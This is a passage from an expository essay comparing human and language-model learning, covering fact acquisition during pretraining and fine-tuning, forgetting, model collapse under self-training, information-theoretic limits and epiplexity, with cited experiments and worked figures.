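People and models may learn different things from a game even if they take the same number of actions. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that two players can follow similar paths without forming the same ideas about the game or revising them in the same way. A player who has understood a game should adapt when its rules change halfway through.

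### Data used before the test

The table sets the new material in these experiments beside what each side had already learned from.

| Experiment | New material | People's earlier experience | Models' earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | One grammar book, a word list and 375 sentence pairs | An adult life, with some linguistics | Enormous amounts of text, with almost no Kalamang |
| Invented instructions | 14 examples | An adult life | 100,000 practice languages for the small network |
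| ARC-AGI-3 | The player's own moves in each game | An adult life, and up to about eight other games in the session | Probably trillions of tokens, and an unknown amount of practice on games |

In the last row, Astra matches or beats people on extra data, since it needs no more moves than a typical successful player. It is still far behind on total data. If its training set is within Patel's range for leading models, it contains at least 62,000 times as many words as a typical 18-year-old has heard. Like learner B, Astra has a prior that took a great deal of data to build and now lets it learn some new things very quickly.

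People's prior experience is also hard to count. The number of words someone has heard or read is a poor measure of how prepared they are for a game about moving blocks, since years of seeing and handling objects probably help more. Many of the participants had presumably played video games, which would have taught them to try every key and look for a goal.

CompressARC, a network described in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), avoids most of these problems by using almost no earlier data. It has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, looking for the shortest description that fits the examples. It solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first and easiest set of puzzles, depending on which puzzles it was given. Opus 5 solved 97.5%. CompressARC's designers built in some knowledge of grids and symmetry,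 but its result shows that a machine can solve some of these puzzles from a handful of examples without pretraining.

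## Making new knowledge last in a model's weights

A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the session ends, because the program running the model discards the vectors that held it. To make the knowledge permanent, a developer has to change the weights by training the model on text that contains it. This usually takes far more text than teaching the model the same thing in a prompt. Because the same weights hold the model's other knowledge, each change can also damage what it learned earlier.

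### How often a model must meet a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues tracked how a model learned individual facts. They continued pretraining OLMo, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and inserted invented passages into its training text, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some of these passages appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps.

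After each encounter, the probability of the right words jumped, then fell as the model trained on other text. The gains from the ten encounters added up, but they faded after the last one. Each tenfold increase in later training steps removed roughly the same share. Chang and colleagues infer that a model may never learn a fact that appears too rarely, however long it trains, because it loses each gain before the fact appears again. Exact repeats raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster.

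More pretraining did not make OLMo learn facts faster. Versions trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about as much from each encounter with a fact, whereas children seem to need fewer exposures per word as they get older. A larger model did learn faster, with the 7-billion-parameter version gaining more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter version.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people to find out how many encounters it takes to fill a model with facts. They estimated how many bits the networks had stored. A birthday picked at random from 67,200 possible dates (200 years of 12 months with 28 days each) carries about 16 bits. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birthday took up about 8 parameters. With 100 encounters per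 fact, they stored half as much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

These figures describe networks storing as many facts as they can, so a fact doesn't necessarily take 1,000 encounters to learn. The figures also come from networks trained on clean text. When seven eighths of the training text was worthless, networks shown each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful information as they did with clean text. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

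### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model may memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 invented people a six-sentence biography stating their birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained a small network on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

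| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, with the facts in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and order | 96.6% |

More repetition did not solve the problem. A larger network trained 1,350 times on each single biography could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but no amount of fine-tuning taught it to answer most of the questions.

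The reason is that a network can predict the next word of a fixed text from anything that comes before it. If Anya Forger's employer always follows her birthday and university, the network can learn to produce the employer from that sequence without linking it to her name, which is all a question supplies. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training a simple classifier to identify the employer from the network's vectors. With one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. With five varied biographies per person, it was right nearly every time as soon as the network had processed the name.

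Most facts on the web appear in many wordings, which is probably why pretrained models can answer questions about famous people. But a company's internal manual may state a fact only once. Varied biographies of some people helped the network answer questions about others who had only one biography. Mixing questions and answers about half the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the rest to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography.

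### Human memory for a fact met once

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that someone who reads a biography of Abraham Lincoln can later answer a question about where he was born. They didn't test any people, so their experiments don't show how the number of exposures a model needs compares with the number a person needs. People can remember a fact after meeting it once, like the preschooler who repeats "ibex" the day after visiting the zoo, but they also forget many facts that they read once and never use.

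Someone who finds a fact interesting may read it once but go over it several times in their head, repeating it silently, picturing it or connecting it with something they already know. A common theory in neuroscience is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event quickly and later replays it to the cortex, which learns more slowly. A model's prompt is a little like the hippocampus, but its contents enter the weights only if a developer arranges it.

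### The same facts by prompt and by fine-tuning

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?" Training makes each word more likely given the words before it, so this sentence makes "A" more likely after "B's mother is" but does little to make "B" more likely after a question about A. People similarly find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards.

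In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both by finetuning and by putting them in the prompt. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Some descriptions always came after the name, and the model was tested on whether it could pick the right name out of four when given only the description.

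With all the descriptions in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. After ordinary fine-tuning it got almost none right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose wrong names that had followed descriptions in its training, so its near-zero score partly reflects which wrong answers were offered and exaggerates how little it had learned.

The advantage of prompting was smaller in other tests, such as one with made-up comparisons like "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another test used descriptions of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance at reversals in this test, probably because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. Both methods struggled when the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to. In a preliminary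 test of learning a skill, a made-up procedure resembling differentiation in calculus, prompting again did better, especially with few examples.

To improve the fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues then put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the enlarged text did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and often better on other tests. They tested only one model, now two years old, but other researchers have found the reversal failure in several models. The results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the information in a text unused, and that a model can make more of it usable by restating the text and drawing conclusions from it before training.

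### Rewriting a document before training on it

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, applied this idea to 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, works in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists the important people, places and ideas in it.
2. The model takes these two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in the document.
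3. The developer trains a second model on everything the first one wrote.

Yang and colleagues expanded the 1.3 million tokens to 455 million and trained Llama 3 8B on the larger set, mixed with general web text to preserve its existing abilities. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the documents.

| Model | Documents available during the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
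| Llama 3 8B | No | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's text | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, through a search program | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's text | Yes, through a search program | 62.6% |

Training gave about 80% as much improvement as looking up the documents. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but adding more helped less and less, perhaps because they repeated the same connections.

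Some of the gain may come from what GPT-4 had already learned about these books in its own training. This can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, less than the small model it helped to train. The small model did benefit from GPT-4's ability to read and draw conclusions.

The new information about the books came from the books. If one chapter connects Anna with Boris and another connects Boris with a bank, EntiGraph can write down the link between Anna and the bank, which the second model might never have made for itself. Yang and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified formula:

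accuracy ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here t is the number of texts written, p is the share of connections that the documents state outright, and C is the share that can be reached by chaining those together. Some connections come up more easily than others, so a fraction μ_k of them each have a chance a_k of appearing in the next text. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off near p + C, because rewriting can't add connections that the documents don't support.

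*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training text. The researchers give Qwen2.5 7B a short passage and ask it to list the passage's implications. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each of five such lists, test the copies on questions about the passage, and train the original model to write more lists like the one that worked best. The table shows how accurately the model answered questions about new passages from memory.

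| Training text | One passage | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL raised accuracy on a single passage by 13.5 points compared with training on the passage alone. About half of the gain came from writing any list at all, and the rest from learning to write better ones. But SEAL also depends on outside questions with known answers. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 trials in two rounds of training would take four to six hours if run one after another.

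Zweiger and colleagues also had a small Llama model choose how to train itself on simplified ARC puzzles, for instance by rotating the example grids to make more examples. Training this way succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the model had learned to choose and none when it only saw the examples in its prompt. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar skills in general.

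### How new facts displace old ones

When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) groups the usual remedies into three families: training on some old data with the new, as Yang and colleagues did; limiting how much the important weights can change; and freezing the old weights while adding new ones for each task.

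In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the problem without mixing in old data. They taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it questions that required using the facts, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

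Some runs used distillation, where the teacher was a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt. The table shows accuracy on the first nineteen facts after training on the twentieth.

| Training for each fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the model wrote and the teacher corrected | 27% to 31% |
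| 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences | 46% |

On a second set of facts, the model scored 37% after training on varied examples and 3% after training on repeated statements. How well it remembered a fact depended far more on how the researchers taught later facts than on how they taught that one. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact after learning ten more by repetition, but 44% to 48% after learning ten more from varied examples, however it had learned the earlier fact. The benefit may come partly from varied examples changing the weights less overall.

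A forgotten fact often leaves a trace in the model. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Many of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the newer fact may have interfered with the older one. They don't show that the lost answers can be recovered.

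Even the best method damaged the model's other abilities. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, the model scored 62% on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and following a format, down from 81%. For twenty facts, a prompt is clearly better. When the original model had a fact in its prompt, it answered 91% of questions about that fact correctly, though under a more lenient marking scheme, and its weights did not change.

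Other results suggest that different kinds of change need different methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) finds that prompt-based methods adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later tasks. Distillation builds up knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts best, but it can go wrong when the scores it learns from contain errors. In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) leave the weights unchanged and learn small adjustments to the model's internal vectors, with similar tasks sharing adjustments. They report less forgetting than with strong versions of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. None of these results amounts to a model that can keep learning for years as an employee does.

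### The cost of one more skill

Patel's main example of inefficient learning is the hundreds of experts that companies pay to teach a pretrained model each new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points to job advertisements in which the data companies Mercor and Surge seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He compares this to a person needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to tidy a Word file. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts, because a model must already have some chance of producing a correct answer before training can reward it.

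The experiments support part of Patel's claim. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often took hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, far more than a person usually needs for a simple office task. But those examples need not come from hundreds of experts. EntiGraph and SEAL generated theirs by computer from a single document, although they mostly taught facts, and writing a securities filing also takes judgement. Researchers could test the claim by reducing the number of expert examples until the model's performance fell.

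A prompt can teach some skills much more efficiently, as with GPT-3's stray-symbol puzzles and Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into Kalamang. Patel's claim is therefore too broad if it covers everything a pretrained model can learn, but it is more convincing for skills that a model must perform reliably without instructions. Prompts also have limits. The best model in Dou and colleagues' February test completed only 24% of tasks based on new documents.

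Patel himself explains why companies can afford such inefficient training. They train a model once and then run it in billions of sessions, while every person has to learn a skill separately. Suppose that experts and computation for one skill cost $10 million, and that the alternative is a manual in the prompt that costs one cent to process each time. These are invented figures, but the break-even point is easy to find:

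sessions needed = training cost / prompt cost per session = $10,000,000 / $0.01 = 1 billion

If users need the skill ten billion times, training costs a tenth of a cent per session, and putting the manual in the prompt costs one cent. If one company needs it 100,000 times, training costs $100 per session, and the prompt still costs one cent, or $1,000 in total. At least part of the training also has to be repeated whenever the rules change.

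Spreading the cost therefore works best for common skills that stay the same, such as writing code in a popular language. It works badly for one firm's accounting rules or one client's habits, which come up in few sessions. Patel thinks many office tasks are common enough for companies to train models on them in advance, but that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. For those problems, a model has to learn from what the user puts in the prompt or be fine-tuned on a few documents without losing what it already knows.

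## When a model trains only on its own outputs

EntiGraph worked from documents that people had written, and SEAL needed questions with known answers. A developer could do without both by letting a model generate text freely, training a successor on that text, and repeating the process. The mathematics of imitation, a theorem about information and the effects of random sampling give strong reasons to think that this process can't keep producing better models.

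### Copying a model reproduces it

Call the first model Q and its successor R. If a developer trains R to predict text that Q wrote, R's expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q's text, the loss from Q's own randomness that no successor can avoid. KL(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from any difference between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when R is an exact copy of Q.

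For example, suppose people follow "salt and" with "pepper" 90% of the time and "vinegar" 10%, but Q gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20%. The table shows the expected loss of three possible successors to Q.

| R's probability for "pepper" | Loss on Q's text | Loss on people's text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.526 | 0.441 |
| 80%, the same as Q | 0.500 | 0.362 |
| 90%, the same as people | 0.545 | 0.325 |

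The successor that matches people has the lowest loss on people's text but the highest loss on Q's text. Training R on Q's text would therefore move it back to 80%, and every later generation would have the same error as Q.

This holds when the developer trains on everything Q writes. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, points out that selecting or repeating some of the text changes what the successor learns to imitate. If the developer gives each text x a weight w(x), the best successor is

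R(x) = w(x) × Q(x) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss doesn't determine the weights, so any improvement has to come from the way the developer sets them.

The weights can come from Q itself. Suppose Q answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The developer collects 25 of its answers and trains the successor on whichever answer is more common. If Q's answers are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But on a question that Q gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. Voting reinforces whichever answer Q already favours, and the developer can't tell from the votes whether that answer is right. The gains also stop after a few rounds, because the successor then gives the same answer every time.

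### Processing cannot add facts about the world

The data-processing inequality covers every other way of processing the text. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to a self-training loop. Let W be the facts about the world that matter for a task, and M_t the model at generation t. If the next model learns only from text that M_t wrote, then

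I(W; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(W; M_t)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For example, a witness who reports a coin toss correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about it. If a second person hears only this report and gets it wrong 10% of the time when passing it on, the second account is right 82% of the time and provides 0.32 bits. Someone who passed the report on perfectly would keep all 0.53 bits, but nobody who hears only the report can provide more than that.

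Random sampling doesn't get around the limit. It gives the model more varied outputs to choose from, but nothing inside the loop shows which of them match the world. A signal S from outside, such as a test result or a measurement, raises the limit:

I(W; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(W; M_t) + I(W; S | M_t)

The last term is the information about the world that S contains and the model does not. The formula gives only an upper limit, so training may fail to use this information.

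In unfinished work, Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own judgements, with no outside standard to correct it. The model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, then decide whether a reply met those wishes. It accepted fewer replies in each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies hadn't changed. Its individual criticisms still looked plausible. The researchers give no figures for this experiment.

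Using a different model as judge may not help much if the two models make the same mistakes. Zenil compared 26 language models' predictions of digit sequences with those of a large set of simple rules. Part of each model's behaviour didn't fit any weighting of the rules, and this part was more similar between models from the same family (average correlation 0.47) than between models from different families (0.29). He made this comparison only after an earlier one had found no family resemblance, so the result needs to be replicated.

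### How sampling loses variety

An exact copy would require an unlimited amount of Q's text. In a limited sample, some rare items go missing by chance. One way to measure variety, D, is the probability that two random draws from a model differ. Suppose each successor reproduces the exact proportions in a sample of N items from its predecessor. Two draws from the successor pick the same item in the sample with probability 1/N, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the predecessor. The expected variety is therefore

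D_{t+1} = (1 − 1/N) × D_t

With N = 100, about 37% of the variety is left after 100 generations (0.99^100). With N = 1 million, 99.99% is left.

Rare items are much easier to lose than common ones, and D mostly reflects the common ones, so the formula may understate the risk even when developers train on billions of tokens. An item that should appear once on average in the sample has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all, however large the sample is. If it doesn't appear, a successor that copied the sample exactly could never produce it again. Real networks give some probability to phrases they haven't seen, which slows the loss.

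The usual settings for generating text can remove variety much faster than chance does. Programs often lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, Q's 80% for "pepper" becomes 88%. If each generation trains on text written at this setting, the probability rises to 94% and then 98% in the next two. The probability of "vinegar" falls from 20% to under 2% in three generations, even with unlimited samples.

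### Model collapse in experiments

Shumailov and colleagues reported model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned the small model OPT-125M on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from them. They then trained the next model on those continuations and repeated this for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting the original articles, and rare content disappeared first. The decline was minor when each training set kept a tenth of the original text.

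In *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, Chen (2025) ran similar loops with a reduced version of GPT-2. The model wrote text from fixed openings such as "The" and "In", trained on it and wrote again. In one test without outside text, the number of distinct word sequences fell exponentially. In another, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 preserved some variety, but the model's perplexity rose dramatically, meaning it got much worse at predicting real writing. When outside text made up 10% of each batch, perplexity stayed low and variety stayed high.

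Chen also proves that including outside text guarantees a minimum level of variety in the model's output. If a share λ of the training data comes from outside and the model fits the mixture exactly, the entropy of its output is at least λ times that of the outside text. With a 10% share, that minimum is only a tenth of the outside text's entropy, and the experiment did much better. The theorem therefore explains why total collapse is avoidable, but not how well a mixture works.

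In these loops, new text replaced most or all of the old. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old text with keeping it. They trained small language models on TinyStories and had each generation write a new set of stories. When each new set replaced the previous one, the loss on real stories from the collection rose with each generation. When the researchers kept the original stories and every later set, the loss stopped rising. Li and colleagues, who reviewed these and other studies, also find that collapse is worst when synthetic text replaces real text.

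A simpler problem shows why keeping the old data helps so much. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and every new batch of data adds a random error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after t generations the variance is t × v. If the developer keeps every batch, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data. Its error moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds only v/100 to the variance. However many generations follow, the total stays below

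v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.65 v

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit with the same factor for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. However, the training set grows with every generation, so training takes more computation each time. Keeping the original data also prevents decline but doesn't improve the model. If the original stories never mention snow, none of the later generations gives the model new information about it.

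These experiments used small models and did little to filter the models' outputs before training on them. Developers who train on synthetic text commonly check it or mix it with other data. The results therefore show the risk of reusing outputs carelessly, but they don't show that models trained partly on synthetic text will get worse.

### How little outside data can be enough

Outside data can correct a model completely even if its share of the training set keeps shrinking. Zenil considers a loop in which a share α_t of the training data at generation t is fresh real-world data and the current model generates the rest. If each successor fits this mixture perfectly, it keeps a fraction 1 − α_t of its predecessor's error. The table compares two ways of reducing the share, counting generations from t = 0.

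| Training rounds completed | Latest share, using 1/(t+2) | Initial error left | Latest share, using 1/(t+2)² | Initial error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 50.5% |

Both shares approach zero, but only the first removes the initial error. With a share of 1/(t+2), the total amount of outside data grows without limit and reaches about 4.2 full training sets after 100 rounds. With 1/(t+2)², the total never exceeds 0.65 of a training set, and half the error remains:

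(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

In practice the 1/(t+2) share would not be enough, because the calculation assumes unlimited samples. If every generation adds a new random error of the same size, as in the example of the average, the variance still grows, though only about a third as fast as with no outside data. A constant share of fresh data keeps the variance bounded. With 10% in every generation, the variance never exceeds about 5.3 times what one generation adds.

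This result corrects the first version of Zenil's paper, which claimed to prove that models inevitably degenerate as the share of outside data approaches zero. According to the revised version, a model that imitates itself perfectly does not change, but imperfect imitation may make it drift or lose variety. The revised version limits these conclusions to the training loops it analyses.

The first version also claimed that searching for short programs that explain the data could escape the data-processing inequality. The revision accepts that these searches obey the inequality too, and that a neural network might learn to perform them. It no longer treats language models as only able to recombine their training data.

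### Working out what the data already implies

The data-processing inequality treats everything that could be worked out from the data as already known. In this sense, someone who is told that two primes multiply to 8,051 has complete information about them, but they still have to factor 8,051 into 83 and 97 before they can use the primes. A learner with limited computation can therefore gain usable knowledge without receiving any new information.

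*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies this point to scientific research. It describes V-information, an earlier measure that counts only the information a learner can extract with its available methods and computation. By this measure, processing can increase information, because it can make a pattern that was too hard to find easy to see.

Zenil tested how much extra computation can achieve with fixed data. He chose 48 rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. He gave several prediction programs the first 16 digits of each sequence and had them predict the next 64. Programs that searched the list did better when he let them consider longer rules, although they still saw only 16 digits. Averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the first 16 digits gave 75% accuracy, compared with 54% for a small transformer trained only on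 those digits. The search programs had a strong prior, since the right rule was always on their list, but they needed more computation to make full use of it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure how much a learner with limited computation can learn from a dataset. They imagine compressing the data in two parts: a program that captures its patterns, and the details that the program can't predict. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

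length of P + expected value of log₂(1 / P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The length of the best program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity. The second term is what still looks random to a learner with that much time.

Alternating zeros and ones have low epiplexity because a very short program predicts them. Coin tosses do too, because no program predicts them better than one that guesses. Essays have more, because predicting them well takes a program that captures grammar, facts and styles of argument.

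Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss of a neural network during training. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss on each token was above the final loss. Suppose a network trains on four batches of a million tokens, and its average loss is 10, 6, 5 and 5 bits per token. The first batch contributes 5 million bits and the second 1 million, for an estimate of 6 million bits, or 750 kilobytes. This method often gives values several times higher than their more rigorous one, though the two rank datasets in mostly the same order.

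One experiment used data from cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | What happened to the loss | Epiplexity |
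|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low |
| 30 | Did not fall | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High |

The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced complex patterns that the model could partly learn. Computation can therefore create data that a model can learn a lot from, but most of the benefit depends on choosing the right computation.

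Some of what the model learned from rule 54 made up for limited computing power. With a larger compute budget, it became worthwhile to train a model that worked through the steps one at a time. That model probably found the short rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. Models with less compute had apparently relied on a larger collection of facts about how particular patterns move and collide.

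A model can also learn a skill that the program generating its data doesn't have. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. Generating such data is easy, but predicting it requires working out which hidden cells could have produced the visible result. The models learned to do this. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, at least while there were few of them, and the computation needed grew exponentially with that number. Similarly, readers of a detective story must infer the murderer from the clues, while the author may have chosen the murderer first.

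These results expose a gap in the argument from imitation. A successor that trains on Q's text in the order Q wrote it can do no better than copy Q. If the developer hides parts of the text or changes its order, the successor has to learn to do something Q may never have had to do. Using records of human chess games, Finzi and colleagues trained one model on the moves followed by the final position and another on the final position followed by the moves. The second task was harder and had higher epiplexity, because the model had to infer the moves that led to the position. After fine-tuning, both models did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the model trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

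Of the three datasets compared, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess records and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact colour of each pixel. This ranking fits the observation that pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause.

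Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can have high epiplexity and still be useless for a particular purpose. Knowing how patterns collide under rule 54 won't necessarily help a model write a contract. None of these experiments trained successive models on their own outputs. The data came from exact programs or from people, so no model learned a predecessor's mistakes. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) builds on this work by using the measure to select and generate training data.

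### Learning by thinking

People also learn without observing anything new. Someone who has never counted the windows in their home can usually count them from memory by imagining a walk through each room. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms they have known for years.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo called this "learning by thinking" in a 2024 article that covers both people and AI systems. She describes several forms, including explaining something to oneself, imagining what would happen, drawing analogies and reasoning. She argues that a mind can learn from what it already contains, paradoxical as that seems, because its resources are limited. It can't work out everything in advance, so it constructs knowledge when a goal calls for it. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about limited computation.

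Thinking without new information limits people in the same way that training only on its own outputs limits a model. If the person counting windows has forgotten the skylight in the attic, recounting from memory will give the same wrong total. They would have to go and look, or ask someone who knows.

### What the argument rules out

A model can't learn new facts about the world from its own text. It can't discover who won an election held after its training data was collected, or the melting point of a new alloy, unless the answer follows from something it already knows. A model also can't improve at anything by simply copying itself, since the copy is at best exact and usually slightly worse.

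A model might still get better at using the information it already has. For example, it could reason at length about a problem, and a developer could train its successor to give the conclusion immediately. The successor could then give better quick answers, because it would imitate the model's considered answers instead of its first guesses. In mathematics, a few axioms imply infinitely many theorems, and the data-processing inequality doesn't limit how many of them a model could derive.

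Mistakes are the greater obstacle. If each step in a chain of reasoning builds on the one before and is right 99% of the time, a hundred steps have only a 37% chance of all being right. In a closed loop, a wrong conclusion enters the training data and is treated the same as a correct one.

Zenil shows that a learner's confidence in its own conclusions can be a poor guide to whether they are right. In a second experiment with hidden rules, a program saw eight digits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them and added one digit in each of 14 rounds. The table compares three ways of supplying the new digits.

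| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 later digits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 88% |
| The true digit where the leading rules disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

The closed loop did hardly better than guessing, yet it looked just as successful by the program's own measure, because in all three cases the chosen rule fitted every digit the program had accepted. Eight digits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, too few to pick out one rule from 11,250, and more computation could not have supplied the missing information.

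A loop can be open even if no person takes part in it, because a system that designs an experiment, runs it and reads the instruments receives new information about the world. A more capable system might also choose better experiments. Zenil therefore objects to the idea that generating text and retraining on it is enough for unlimited improvement, but accepts that machines might improve themselves by other means. He says it would count directly against his view if a system kept making discoveries in different fields that outsiders could confirm, while learning only by imitating its own text, with no independent test and nothing equivalent to building models of how things work.

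## Self-improvement when answers can be checked

Factoring 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. If a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one, a developer can use the difference to improve it. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. A judge scores them. The judge can be the same model, another model or an ordinary program.
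3. The developer keeps the answers with high scores.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those, and the loop starts again with the new model.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts such a loop as self-improvement even if the judge comes from outside, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. This definition covers both a model that marks its own work and one whose work is marked by a computer, but how far each can improve depends heavily on the judge.

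### Judging compared with producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model stands to gain from judging its own answers. They call this the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them right, and the judge keeps 50, of which 30 are right. The kept answers are 60% accurate, compared with 40% for the full set, so the gap is 20 points. A judge that picked answers at random would have a gap of about zero. Retraining the model on the kept answers raises its accuracy by the full gap if it imitates them perfectly, and by less otherwise.

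The researchers drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost every way of judging, although they got some questions right. With some ways of judging, models pretrained with more computation captured more of the possible improvement. The table shows two other kinds of task, trivia questions and 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

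| Qwen2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
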